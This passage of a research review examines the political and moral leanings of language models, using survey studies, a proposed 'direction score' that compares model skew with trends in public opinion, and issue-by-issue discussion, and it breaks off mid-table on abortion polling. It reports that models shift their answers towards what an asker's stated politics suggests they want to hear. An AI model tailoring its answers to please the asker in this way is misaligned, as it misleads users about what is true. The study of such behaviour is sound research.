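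Models that write freely about politics are often neutral as well. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined what six models wrote about 107 issues in the 2026 Swedish election. GPT's texts were mostly balanced on 77 of the issues. Grok's mostly supported the proposition on 50, and no model mostly opposed any proposition. Grok tended to oppose Swiss laws when it had to vote on them but to support Swedish propositions when it wrote about them, and neither tendency had much to do with left and right.

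Another problem is that models may agree with both a statement and its opposite. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Among people, scores on oppositely worded statements had the expected negative correlation, about −0.7 to −0.8. Among models the correlation was +0.6 to +0.8, so models that agreed more with a set of statements also tended to agree more with the reversed ones.

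*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) finds that recent models still change their answers less than people do when a question's wording is reversed. They also give fewer answers at the ends of the scale, which made up 27% of human answers but only 2.4% of those from GPT-5.4-mini.

All six language models in a study by Törnberg and Schimmel landed on the left of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that many researchers use. A tendency to agree with statements cannot explain this result. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements on which agreement is right-wing and only 20 on which it is left-wing, so a model that agreed with everything would land on the right.

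Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the same quiz to eight open models in 300 versions, varying the language, the instructions, the answer labels and the order of the options. On average, the larger models stayed on the left and on the libertarian side of the quiz's libertarian-authoritarian axis. The smallest model landed near the centre, but only because its answers were no more consistent than random ones. About 70% of the largest Gemma model's answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction.

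### Language, refusals and the person asking

Some models' answers on the Swiss referenda depended much more on language than others'. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, while Mistral did so on 50%. Mistral's answers were 17% Yes in German and 82% Yes in Romansh, though it gave only about 28 answers in Romansh and refused the rest.

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) warns that machine translation sometimes reverses the stance of a question. It also describes research in which the answers of models without fine-tuning varied so much with the phrasing that surveys could not assess those models. This casts some doubt on the 2023 comparison of models with and without human feedback, although Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they changed the prompt and the order of the options.

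Refusals can hide a model's political lean. Gemini refused to respond to nearly all of the short German summaries, but to only 13% of the proposals when Barmettler supplied the full booklet. Its absence from the main results is therefore not evidence about its politics.

The largest effect on models' answers comes from who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats on the 500 most partisan Pew questions fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. On a smaller set of questions, the models were asked which answer a person with no stated identity wanted to hear. They picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, which suggests that they treat an unidentified asker as left-wing.

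Törnberg and Schimmel conclude, correctly, that tests of political bias partly measure how a model adapts its answers to the person it assumes is asking. But a user who reveals nothing about their politics will still usually get answers that lean left. When the asker claimed to be an ordinary American or a retiree filling in a survey, the answers moved right by less than a tenth as much as when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

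### The skew by subject

The lean towards secular and self-expression values has the best support because it appears in both survey answers and freely written advice. The finding applies mainly to English and may not hold in Hindi. Models also do not always take the secular side on religion. Two of the OpenAI models that Santurkar and colleagues found to be generally liberal were closest to conservatives on questions about religion.

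Language models also lean left on party-political questions when the wording, option order or answer format changes, at least on average over many questions. The size of this lean is much less certain, and answers differ greatly between topics. Barmettler cites earlier work that found left-wing answers on the environment and welfare but right-wing ones on law and order.

In PoliticsBench, all eight models supported letting a speaker with extreme views give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. GPT supported a $25 minimum wage, while Grok, Claude and one version of Qwen opposed it. Each of these results comes from a single role-play scenario, so they are weak evidence about any one issue. Still, few left-wing parties have a programme that matches this set of positions.

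Uncertainty about the size of the gap between a model and the public does little harm here, because a gap of 10 points can match the direction of moral progress as well as a gap of 20. But the model has to stay on the same side of public opinion when the wording or language of the question changes. Mistral's answers on the Swiss referenda don't meet this condition, because on half of the proposals they depend on the language of the question.

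## Measuring whether a skew points along a trend

A skew is the difference between a model's answers and the public's current answers, and a trend is the difference between the public's current answers and its earlier ones. Anyone with all three sets of answers can check whether the skew points the same way as the trend. Most existing research measures which year's public a model resembles, or how much a model knows about changing opinion, but not the direction of the model's own skew.

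### Which year's public a model resembles

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared models' answers with those from three waves of the World Values Survey. They used Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score, which depends on the Wasserstein distance between two sets of answers.

An invented question with four options shows how the score works:

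| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The distance is the average number of steps people would have to move along the scale for the public's answers to match the model's. Adding up the shares from the left gives running totals of 40, 70 and 90% for the public and 60, 90 and 100% for model A. The differences of 20, 20 and 10 points sum to 50, so the average person would have to move half a step. The longest possible move is three steps, so the score is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.83.

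Model B also scores 0.83. Its running totals are 20, 50 and 80%, which differ from the public's by the same amounts as model A's, but in the other direction. Model A agrees with the statement more than the public does and model B agrees less, but the score only measures how far each model's answers are from the public's.

Liu and colleagues found 75 opinion questions that appeared in the survey's fifth, sixth and seventh waves, which ran from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. They asked each model what percentage of people would choose each option. The estimates from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched the latest wave better than the earlier two.

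The choice of countries favoured this result. Liu and colleagues kept a country only if the model matched its seventh-wave answers about as well as the all-country average did. That left GPT-5 with six places, including Argentina, Japan and Taiwan, and DeepSeek-R1 with seven, including Australia, Germany and the United States. Because these places were selected for a good match on the latest wave, the models are likely to match their earlier answers somewhat less well.

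Still, the result is unsurprising. Liu and colleagues suggest that it arises because the people who give feedback during post-training are alive now and because the internet holds far more recent writing than old writing. Either cause would make a model's values resemble those of the present public, whichever way values had changed over time.

The result therefore shows which wave a model's answers are closest to, but not the direction of their skew. If agreement with a statement was 40%, 50% and 60% in the three waves, any model above 55% fits the latest wave best, whether it is well ahead of the public at 75% or slightly behind at 57%.

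### How models picture changing countries

Daryani and colleagues, who found six reversals in the paths of 40 countries across the cultural map, also tested whether models could reproduce those paths. They gave the map's ten questions to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, and asked each model to estimate how a population would answer. They described the population in three ways: only as "a population of adults", by country, or by country and survey year. They repeated every prompt ten times, averaged the estimates and placed the averages on the map.

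When given only a country's name, the models were fairly accurate. They missed the country's latest position by 0.15 to 0.24 units on average, on a map where the typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre. To see how current the models' portrayals were, the researchers found the survey closest to each one and counted the years between that survey and the country's latest.

| Model | Average lag | Countries where the latest survey fits best | Share of real change reproduced | Reversals reproduced |
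|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% | 56% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 58% | 68% | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 58% | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 45% | 1 of 6 |

The lags cover the 36 countries that moved appreciably. On average across those countries, every model still fitted the latest survey best, as in Liu and colleagues' test. But for many individual countries, a model best fitted a survey from one or two waves earlier.

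A model's picture of a country's values can be behind the public's actual position on one axis and ahead of it on the other. Claude, Gemini and GPT placed countries slightly too close to the traditional end of the map. A lag would produce this error, since nearly all the countries were becoming more secular. But Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries closer to the self-expression end than the latest surveys did.

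The version with years shows how much the models' estimates change over time. In the ten countries that moved in a fairly constant direction, the models reproduced a median of 45 to 68% of the distance. Naming the latest survey year barely improved their estimates for that year.

Reversals were harder. To pass, a model's path had to turn by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and cover at least half the real distance around the turn. Only four of the 24 attempts passed: Claude and GPT on Japan, GPT on Indonesia, and Gemini on Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned at the right survey but covered only 19% of the real distance.

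### The shuffling test

A model could score well on direction without any country-specific information. Nearly every country drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that shifted every country that way would usually be right. Daryani and colleagues devised a test for this.

They treated each change between two surveys as an arrow and took the cosine of the angle between the model's arrow and the country's. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They then mismatched the periods, for instance by comparing the model's change for 2005 to 2012 with the country's change for 2012 to 2017. If the mismatched arrows align just as well, the model captures only the country's general drift and not the changes particular to each period.

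Matching the correct periods raised Gemini's average cosine by 0.12 and Claude's by 0.09, though Claude's gain was only just distinguishable from zero. The gains for GPT (0.05) and Qwen (0.00) were not distinguishable from zero. GPT did better in the 14 countries with four surveys, where the steps can be shuffled in more ways. Qwen reproduced the largest share of the change, but no version of the test showed that it matched the timing.

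A larger study of single questions found much the same. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, each covering one question in one country at two dates. In France, for example, the share who thought people worried too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs fell from 46.5% in 2010 to 17.4% in 2020. Six models predicted the answers for both years. In 80 to 87% of the pairs where opinion had really shifted, a model's two predictions were both closer to one year's results than to the other's, so the model was in effect predicting the same year's opinion for both dates.

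The models' knowledge of trends also depended on the subject. For large shifts, Saha and colleagues found that models predicted the right direction 82 to 94% of the time on family and life priorities, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality.

### Predictions and the model's own answers

All of these studies asked models to describe other people. A model that describes a country's values accurately may give quite different answers when asked for its own, just as an anthropologist can describe the values of Jordan in 2001 and in 2018 without sharing either set. Someone can also hold modern opinions without knowing any history, so a model's mistakes about past changes in values do not show that its own values go against those changes.

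The difference between predicting and answering is large enough to measure. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in four ways: plainly, with a mention of the user's country, with an instruction to play a person from that country, and as a request to predict such a person's answer. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its plain English answers by an average of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt only mentioned the user's country, the difference was 0.17.

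When asked to predict how people in a country had answered, three of the four models came closer to the real answers than they did with any other prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well whether it predicted the answers or played a person from the country. Wedgwood and colleagues measure the improvement against a country's current answers and use no earlier survey, so their term for it, "directional alignment", does not mean a match with the direction of a trend.

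A test of a model's own skew therefore has to use its plain answers, even though wording and forced choices affect them.

### The direction score

A direct test needs three numbers for each issue, all on the same scale: public opinion at an earlier date, public opinion now, and the model's answer. These numbers give two lists of differences.

*trend v = opinion now − opinion then*

*skew s = model's answer − opinion now*

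The direction score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

*direction score = (v · s) ÷ (|v| × |s|)*

Here *v · s* is the sum, over all issues, of the trend multiplied by the skew. The length |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared trends, and |s| is the same for the skews. A score of 1 means that the model's differences from the public are exactly proportional to the public's changes and in the same direction. A score of 0 means that the skew has no overall relation to the trend, and −1 means that it points in exactly the opposite direction. This score compares how a model differs from the public with how the public has moved, whereas Daryani and colleagues used a cosine to compare a country's imagined movement with its real movement.

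The score doesn't require anyone to decide which answer to a question is the liberal one, because reversing a question changes the sign of both its trend and its skew, and their product stays the same. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the skew, so a model one point ahead of the public on every issue gets the same result as a model ten points ahead. If a model has no skew, there is no angle to measure.

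The following numbers are invented. The scale runs from −1, where everyone is opposed, to +1, where everyone is in favour.

| Issue | Opinion then | Opinion now | Model | Trend v | Skew s | v × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay rights | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Women's equality | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Redistribution | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Free speech | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.03 |
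| Animals | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.33. The trend has a length of about 0.97 and the skew about 0.69, and multiplying these lengths gives about 0.67. The score is therefore 0.33 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.49. Squaring the score gives the share of the skew's squared length that lies along the trend, about 24%.

If we exclude redistribution and free speech, the score rises to about 1.00. A researcher who had asked only about the other three issues would have reported that the model's skew matched the trend almost perfectly.

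Redistribution lowers the score more than free speech does, even though the model goes against the trend only on free speech. Removing redistribution alone raises the score to 0.71, while removing free speech alone raises it to 0.60. Redistribution has no trend in this example, so the model's large skew there adds nothing to the numerator and a lot to the denominator. A middling score can therefore come from values that oppose the trend or from values on issues that have no trend. These are different problems for the realist reply, so the score should always come with the issue-by-issue numbers.

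### Choosing and weighting the issues

A researcher can also change the score without leaving anything out, by asking more questions about one issue. If the survey in the example had three questions about gay rights instead of one, all with the same numbers, the score would be 0.67. If it instead had three questions about redistribution, such as the minimum wage, top tax rates and benefits, the score would be 0.34, even though the model and the public are the same in both cases.

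Real question lists are lopsided in this way. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) lists 17 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Six ask whether the government should spend more on something or do more about poverty and inequality. None is about animals or free speech. The paper uses the list to test whether models can predict opinion, but a direction score based on it would give economic policy about a third of the weight.

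Averaging related questions first, so that each issue counts once, removes some of the arbitrariness. Wedgwood and colleagues do something similar with survey questions that share a checklist. Researchers still have to decide whether abortion and gay rights are one issue or two, and whether the treatment of animals should count as much as the treatment of women. These are partly moral judgments, so they can't be settled by a statistical rule. At the least, researchers should fix the list of issues and their weights before seeing the model's answers.

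Comparing only the most common answer at each date would miss much of the change. In Bangladesh, the share who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but it was still the most common answer. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs in which opinion had shifted.

### Where opinion has nowhere left to go

The clearest cases of moral progress are a problem for the score. Add slavery to the invented example, and suppose that support for abolition rose from −0.5 to the maximum of 1.0 and the model is also at 1.0. The trend is large, at 1.5, but the skew is zero, so the direction score drops from 0.49 to 0.27 even though the model agrees completely with the most secure moral change in the list.

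The problem gets worse if the model's answer is slightly more moderate. Models seldom choose the ends of a scale, and if this one answered 0.9 on slavery, the score would fall to 0.14. The drop would look like doubt about abolition, though it came only from the model's tendency to avoid extreme answers.

One remedy is to leave out issues on which nearly everyone agrees, because only the skew on the others needs defending. Another is to measure how much of the remaining distance the model has covered. In the example, the public could move another 0.5 on gay rights and the model is 0.3 ahead of the public, so the model has covered 60% of the distance. On animals it has covered only 11%. This correction gives models more credit on nearly settled issues, but small differences near the maximum can produce large percentages.

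### Dates and survey errors

The measured trend depends on the period chosen. In the survey figures that Ghenis gives the models, the share of Americans who said same-sex relations were not wrong was 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990 and 62% in 2021. The share rose by only 2 points from 1973 to 1990, but by 49 points from 1990 to 2021. The trend and the skew must also refer to the same population, since countries such as Australia and Pakistan have moved in opposite directions on some questions.

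Present opinion also appears in both lists, with a plus sign in the trend and a minus sign in the skew. If the latest survey overstates support for something by 0.1, the trend comes out 0.1 too high and the skew 0.1 too low. Errors of this kind make models look more opposed to the trend than they are. Using half of the latest survey's respondents to calculate the trend and the other half to calculate the skew would prevent random error from causing this bias.

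Changes in how a survey is conducted can look like changes in opinion. Ghenis notes that the General Social Survey interviewed people face to face until 2020, used a mixture of methods in 2021, and then moved mainly to the web, where people may be more candid about sensitive subjects. Some of the measured change in those years may therefore be a change in what people were willing to admit.

### What counts as a high score

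With few issues, a fairly high score can easily arise by chance. If the skew in the five-issue example pointed in a random direction, it would score 0.49 or more about one time in six. A score that high would be very unlikely by chance with a hundred unrelated issues. But survey questions are usually related, so a hundred of them may amount to only a dozen or so separate issues.

Chance is also too easy a standard, because a model that leans the same way on every issue can appear to follow historical trends. All the trends in the example are zero or positive, so a model that is 0.2 higher than the public on every issue in the table, even those where opinion hasn't moved, would score 0.74, well above the original model.

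A test adapted from Daryani and colleagues' shuffling test could separate the two. A researcher would write every question so that agreement is the liberal answer, then shuffle the model's skews among the issues, so that its skew on redistribution might be assigned to animals. For the invented model, the average score over all possible shuffles is 0.38. Most of its 0.49 therefore comes from a general lean, and only 0.11 comes from leaning further on the issues where opinion has changed more.

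University graduates' answers also differ from those of the whole public, so a model's direction score can be compared with theirs. If the model scored no higher than graduates, its score would not be evidence that it had learned anything beyond the opinions of the people who wrote most of its training text.

### Scores for real models

No published study appears to have computed this direction score for a real model's own answers, although several include some of what the score requires. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared models with a representative sample of Americans on 116 short moral scenarios. Most models gave more weight to care and fairness than the Americans did, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Among models from the same company, the larger and more capable ones were further from the human answers. The skew is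 well defined, but the human answers come from a single survey, so there is no trend to compare it with.

*ProgressGym* (2024) uses nine centuries of historical text and 18 language models that represent past periods. Its tasks include following values as they change and predicting the next change. It aims to develop training methods that could keep up with moral progress, which is more ambitious than checking whether today's chatbots lie along the trend.

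The check would be fairly easy to run. The World Values Survey and the General Social Survey already contain decades of public opinion, and the models can answer the same questions in an afternoon. Agreeing on the issues and their weights is harder, since reasonable choices can put the invented model's score anywhere from 0.14 to 1.00. Until someone makes and defends those choices, single issues are better evidence than an overall score.

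## Slavery, punishment, equality and sexuality

Any current chatbot will condemn slavery, torturing suspects until they confess, denying women the vote, and segregating schools by race. The rejection of these practices is among the most secure changes in moral opinion. A model's agreement is weak evidence that its values follow moral progress, because nearly everyone who uses it already holds the same views.

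### The ceiling effect

Americans' approval of interracial marriage is now so close to universal that a model has almost no room to be more liberal than the public, a problem called a ceiling effect. In 1958, 4% of Americans approved of marriages between black and white people, and many states still banned them. By 2021, 94% approved. A model can be at most 6 points ahead of the public, and a clumsily worded question could produce a gap that size.

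Agreement at the ceiling also says very little about where a model's values come from. Suppose that slavery is wrong, and compare two explanations of a model's answer. In one, the model's values track moral truth. In the other, the model repeats the opinions of people who were alive when developers trained it. The answer favours the first explanation only if this ratio is well above 1:

*probability of condemning slavery if the values track the truth ÷ probability of condemning slavery if the model repeats present opinion*

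A current language model would almost certainly condemn slavery whether or not it was only repeating its training text, so its answer is little evidence either way. A model trained only on text from before 1700 would be a better test. Few of its sources would have rejected slavery outright, so if the model did, repetition would be a poor explanation.

People who agree on a moral principle can still disagree about how it applies in particular cases, and a model can lean to one side on those cases. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 48% of Americans said that torture was acceptable in some circumstances in anti-terrorism efforts, and 49% said that it never was. In 2024 Californians voted down a constitutional amendment to ban involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime, while Nevadans passed a similar one. A model that opposed both practices would be ahead of part of the public on these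 narrow questions, but not on the broader question of whether torture or slavery is wrong.

The more useful cases are the ones where opinion is still moving and has room left to move.

### Same-sex relations

Few moral opinions have changed as much within one lifetime as Americans' views of same-sex relations. In the General Social Survey, acceptance rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), based on different polling questions, shows a similar rise but also a recent fall. Support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, and was 65% in May 2026. The share who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, dropped to 64% the next year and is now 62%.

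So moral acceptance of same-sex relations among Americans has lost 9 of the 31 points it had gained, and support for same-sex marriage has lost 6 of 44. Most of the fall is among Republicans. Their acceptance of same-sex relations dropped by 21 points in four years, to 35%, about where it was between 2005 and 2014. Acceptance fell by 8 points among independents, to 64%, and hardly changed among Democrats, at 81%.

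The best single-issue measurement of models is also on this subject. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, using 30 versions of the instructions. One question asks how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini answered 10 every time.

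That is well above the average even in a permissive country such as Canada, which was about 7.7 out of 10 in 2020, calculated from Jackson and Medvedev's data. The instructions also told each model that it was a human being, and many versions specified an average or typical one. A 10 is far too high as an estimate of what an average human thinks, but the models may have ignored the role and answered as they would have without it.

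All four of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest in the study, was less predictable. Its answer to 25 of the 29 other versions differed from its answer to the first. The standard deviation was 1.23 points on the ten-point scale, so most of the changes must have been small, but they are large enough that no single answer from Claude is reliable. Llama 3.1 refused to answer any of the 30 versions, and Nguyen and Ahmad rightly leave its refusals out instead of scoring them as moderate opinions.

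Comparing a model to an average has another problem. The Canadian average of 7.7 combines individual answers that range from 1 to 10, so a model that always answers 10 might be giving the most common human answer. Similarly, a model that always says same-sex relations are acceptable is 38 points above the American average of 62%, even though it gives the same answer as most Americans.

A model can also appear to be ahead of the public because its information is old. Daryani and colleagues found that models' descriptions of national values lag several years behind the latest surveys. Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations was 9 points higher in 2022 than in 2026, so a model that reproduced the opinions of 2022 would appear 9 points ahead of the public in 2026 without having anticipated any change in opinion.

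On this issue, the models with measured answers are ahead of the public in the direction American opinion has moved since the 1970s, although opinion has moved the other way since 2022. The four-year decline does not cancel the change of the previous five decades, and values that track a long-term trend are supposed to last through short reversals. A decline that continued for another ten years or spread to Democrats would be a reason for doubt. In the parts of Asia and Africa where opinion has hardly moved, the models have no clear local trend to be ahead of.

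### Divorce

Acceptance of divorce has followed a similar path, with much less argument. In 2001, 59% of Americans called divorce morally acceptable. Gallup later found that this share had risen significantly and levelled off at about 75%, and its *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports 74% in May 2026.

Overall acceptance of divorce stayed flat, but within a year it fell by 14 points among independents and rose by 12 points among Republicans. Part of this may be noise, because subgroups in a poll are small. In the same year, acceptance of five other behaviours, including birth control and having a baby outside marriage, fell by six to nine points. Americans are still more permissive about most of the behaviours Gallup tracks than they were 25 years ago, but the trend has largely stopped or reversed.

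Research on early models would suggest that they are far more accepting of divorce than people are. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested small models such as GPT-2 (2019) and BLOOM (2022). For 19 subjects from the World Values Survey, it compared the probability each model gave to sentences calling a behaviour justifiable, right or ethical in a given country with the probability it gave to the opposite sentences. The results were scaled from −1 (never justifiable) to +1 (always justifiable). The survey respondents averaged −0.58, while the five models averaged between 0.10 and 0.47.

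These models were not morally ahead of people. The 19 topics included cheating on taxes, taking bribes and political violence, as well as divorce and homosexuality. A model that rates nearly everything as acceptable will match every permissive trend in history, but it will also approve of bribery. The models' ratings also varied far less between countries than people's did. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's ratings followed the survey answers much more closely, so the early results are mainly useful as a warning. A test of whether models are ahead on divorce should also include a behaviour that has not become more acceptable, to check that the models distinguish between the two.

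The evidence on current models' views of divorce is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that models' everyday advice leans towards secular and self-expression values, at least in English, and people with those values tend to accept divorce. A model that always called divorce acceptable would be 26 points ahead of the American average, but it would agree with about three-quarters of Americans. Current models probably agree with the majority and are somewhat ahead of the average. That gap would be in the direction American opinion has moved since 2001, although the trend has paused.

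### Women's roles

Public opinion is now nearly unanimous on some questions about women, but not on others. In 1937, 33% of Americans said they would vote for a qualified woman for president. By 2019, 94% said they would, so a model can hardly be ahead of the public on that question.

Opinion on the division of work at home has more room to change. The General Social Survey has asked people whether it is much better for everyone if the man earns the money and the woman takes care of the home and family. In 1977, 66% agreed. By 1994 about a third did. Agreement then rose slightly and was still about a third in 2012, almost two decades later, before falling to about a quarter in 2018. Extending a straight line through the first two figures would have put agreement near zero by about 2012.

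Post-training seems to push models in the same direction. Neuman and colleagues found a liberal shift in a fine-tuned Llama model, and most of it was on the sexism scale. But they compared this one model with an earlier version of it, not with the public.

The Political Compass Test covers several of these subjects. Its statements include that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, that good parents sometimes have to spank their children, and that the death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes. The larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested scored on the libertarian side, so they probably reject at least some of these statements, but their scores do not show which ones.

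Models are probably ahead of the public on women's roles, in the direction that opinion has moved for about fifty years. The evidence covers only the views models state, and a model can reject a sexist statement in a questionnaire and still make the engineer in a story a man. Mohammadi and colleagues mention a well-known finding of similar associations in word embeddings, an older way of representing words by the words that appear near them: "woman" was closely associated with "homemaker" and "man" with "computer programmer". Surveys of people have the same limitation, so comparing models with the public is still fair, but the comparison doesn't measure how either behaves.

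### Corporal punishment of children

In 1986 about 84% of Americans agreed that it is sometimes necessary to discipline a child with "a good, hard spanking". By 2012 about 70% did. Laws elsewhere have changed much faster. In 1979 Sweden became the first country to ban all corporal punishment of children, and more than 60 countries have followed.

Spanking would be an unusually good issue for testing models. The trend away from it has lasted decades and crossed many borders, yet most Americans still accepted spanking in 2012. A model that rejected it would therefore disagree with most of those Americans, which it does not do when it accepts divorce or condemns slavery. The model would not simply be repeating American public opinion, but it might be repeating child psychologists, because the training text contains a great deal of their advice and very little from parents who spank their children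 and see nothing to discuss.

The evidence about what models would say is suggestive. Kirgis found that most models give less weight to authority than Americans do, and respect for a parent's authority is a common reason for defending spanking. Together with the Political Compass results, this makes it more likely than not that models are less approving of spanking than the American public, which would put them further along the historical trend. A researcher could settle whether models are less approving by asking current ones the survey's question in several wordings, with the option to disagree only somewhat.

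### The death penalty

The direction of American opinion on the death penalty depends on the starting date. *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* (Miller, 2026) reports that Gallup has polled on the question since 1936. Support for executing convicted murderers was lowest in 1966, at 42%, and highest in 1994, at 80%. In the latest poll, 49% were in favor and 45% were opposed. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that this is the first reading below 50% since 1971.

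A model that supported the death penalty in 30% of its answers would be 19 points less supportive than the public. Whether that difference matches the historical trend depends on the year from which the trend is measured.

| Starting year | Support then | Change by 2026 | Direction of the model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 42% | Up 7 points | Against the trend |
| 1971 | 49% | None | No trend to follow |
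| 1994 | 80% | Down 31 points | Along the trend |

Opposition to the death penalty is probably part of a long trend, but American polls alone don't establish that. Support for the death penalty in those polls rose for almost three decades up to 1994, and an observer that year could have concluded that moral progress favoured executions. The direction is clearer in the history of law. The medieval courts Huemer describes hanged people for petty theft, governments have been shortening the list of capital crimes for centuries, and more than half of the world's countries have now abolished the death penalty altogether.

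Polls also show different trends over the last few years. The Death Penalty Information Center, a non-profit group that tracks executions and public opinion, describes support as falling steadily since 1994. Gallup's question about morality shows a similar decline over the past two decades. *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (Bedard, 2026) reports that the share who find the death penalty morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2006 to a record low of 52% in May 2026. But *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found 66% in favour in July 2026, up from 60% in 2021. The 2021 figure was unusually low, and Pew's result for 2019 was 65%, so on this evidence opinion has been roughly flat.

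Most of the difference between Gallup's 49% and Pew's 66% comes from how the pollsters reach people. Gallup interviews by telephone, while Pew now surveys mainly online. In 2019 and 2020 Pew ran both kinds of survey at about the same times, and support was 9 to 13 points higher online. Subtracting that difference from Pew's latest figure leaves 53 to 57%, which is still above Gallup's. People may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they favour executions.

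Whether a model appears more or less liberal than the public can depend on the poll used for comparison. A model that supported the death penalty in 58% of its answers would be 8 points more liberal than the public in Pew's survey and 9 points less liberal than the public in Gallup's. The latest Gallup poll followed a failed execution in Tennessee, and its 3-point drop in support from 2025 is within the sampling error of a survey of 1,200 people. A change that small is not enough to conclude that a model has fallen behind the public or moved ahead of it.

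Education is also related to opinion on the death penalty, but mostly among Democrats. In the Pew survey, 71% of Americans with no more than a high-school education favour the death penalty, against 52% of those with a postgraduate degree. The figures are 60% and 36% among Democrats, and 87% and 81% among Republicans. A model that firmly opposed the death penalty would therefore resemble highly educated Democrats rather than highly educated people in general, about half of whom support it.

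### Law and order

An older finding suggests that models might not oppose the death penalty at all. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on political statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European Union countries, and checked whether their answers stayed the same when the wording changed. Larger models were more consistent. They took left-wing positions on the environment, the welfare state and a liberal society, but right-wing positions on law and order. They had no consistent preference on migration and foreign policy.

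The right-wing exception does not appear in more recent results. Barmettler tested 66 models, many of them released in 2025 and 2026, and found no significant lean on security in either direction, though the test had few questions on the subject. The models may have changed, since developers have replaced nearly all those available in early 2024. The tests also differed, because Ceron and colleagues looked at which positions the models supported, while Barmettler compared the models with members of the Swiss parliament. A model could agree with several tough-on-crime statements and still be no further right than the average member.

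So the evidence does not show that current models lean either left or right on crime, whereas their left-wing lean on most other subjects is fairly clear.

Neither study provides much evidence about the death penalty. Switzerland and every country in the European Union have abolished it, so people who write questionnaires for elections there have little reason to ask about it. A model might endorse more police and longer sentences but still reject the death penalty, as many European conservatives do.

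The Political Compass results are weak evidence that models oppose the death penalty, and the results on law and order show no clear leaning. It is therefore too early to say that models are ahead of the American public on this issue. If they do turn out to oppose executions, their view will match the direction in which the law has been moving for centuries, and they will be ahead of the American public, which supported executions less in 1966 than it does today.

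## Abortion, immigration and gender identity

Educated progressives hold distinctive views on abortion, immigration and gender identity, but the public has not moved towards those views as steadily as it came to accept divorce. American opinion on abortion is roughly where it was thirty years ago. Opinion on immigration swings back and forth, and American polls on changing one's gender go back only five years.

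### Public opinion on abortion

In 1975, two years after *Roe v. Wade* made abortion legal throughout the United States, 21% of Americans thought it should be legal under any circumstances and 22% thought it should always be illegal. In May 2026, Gallup (2026) found that these shares were 33% and 17%. Support for legal abortion under any circumstances rose and fell between those years, reaching 33% in 1991 and returning to 21% by 2009.

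Since 1994 Gallup has also asked people with intermediate views whether abortion should be legal in most circumstances or only a few. Scoring the four answers at equal steps from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal) gives a rough average for each year.

| Survey | Any circumstances | Most | Only a few | None | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1994 | 33% | 13% | 38% | 13% | 5.6 |
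| May 2009 | 22% | 15% | 37% | 23% | 4.6 |
| May 2022 | 35% | 18% | 32% | 13% | 5.9 |
| May 2026 | 33% | 15% | 32% | 17% | 5.5 |

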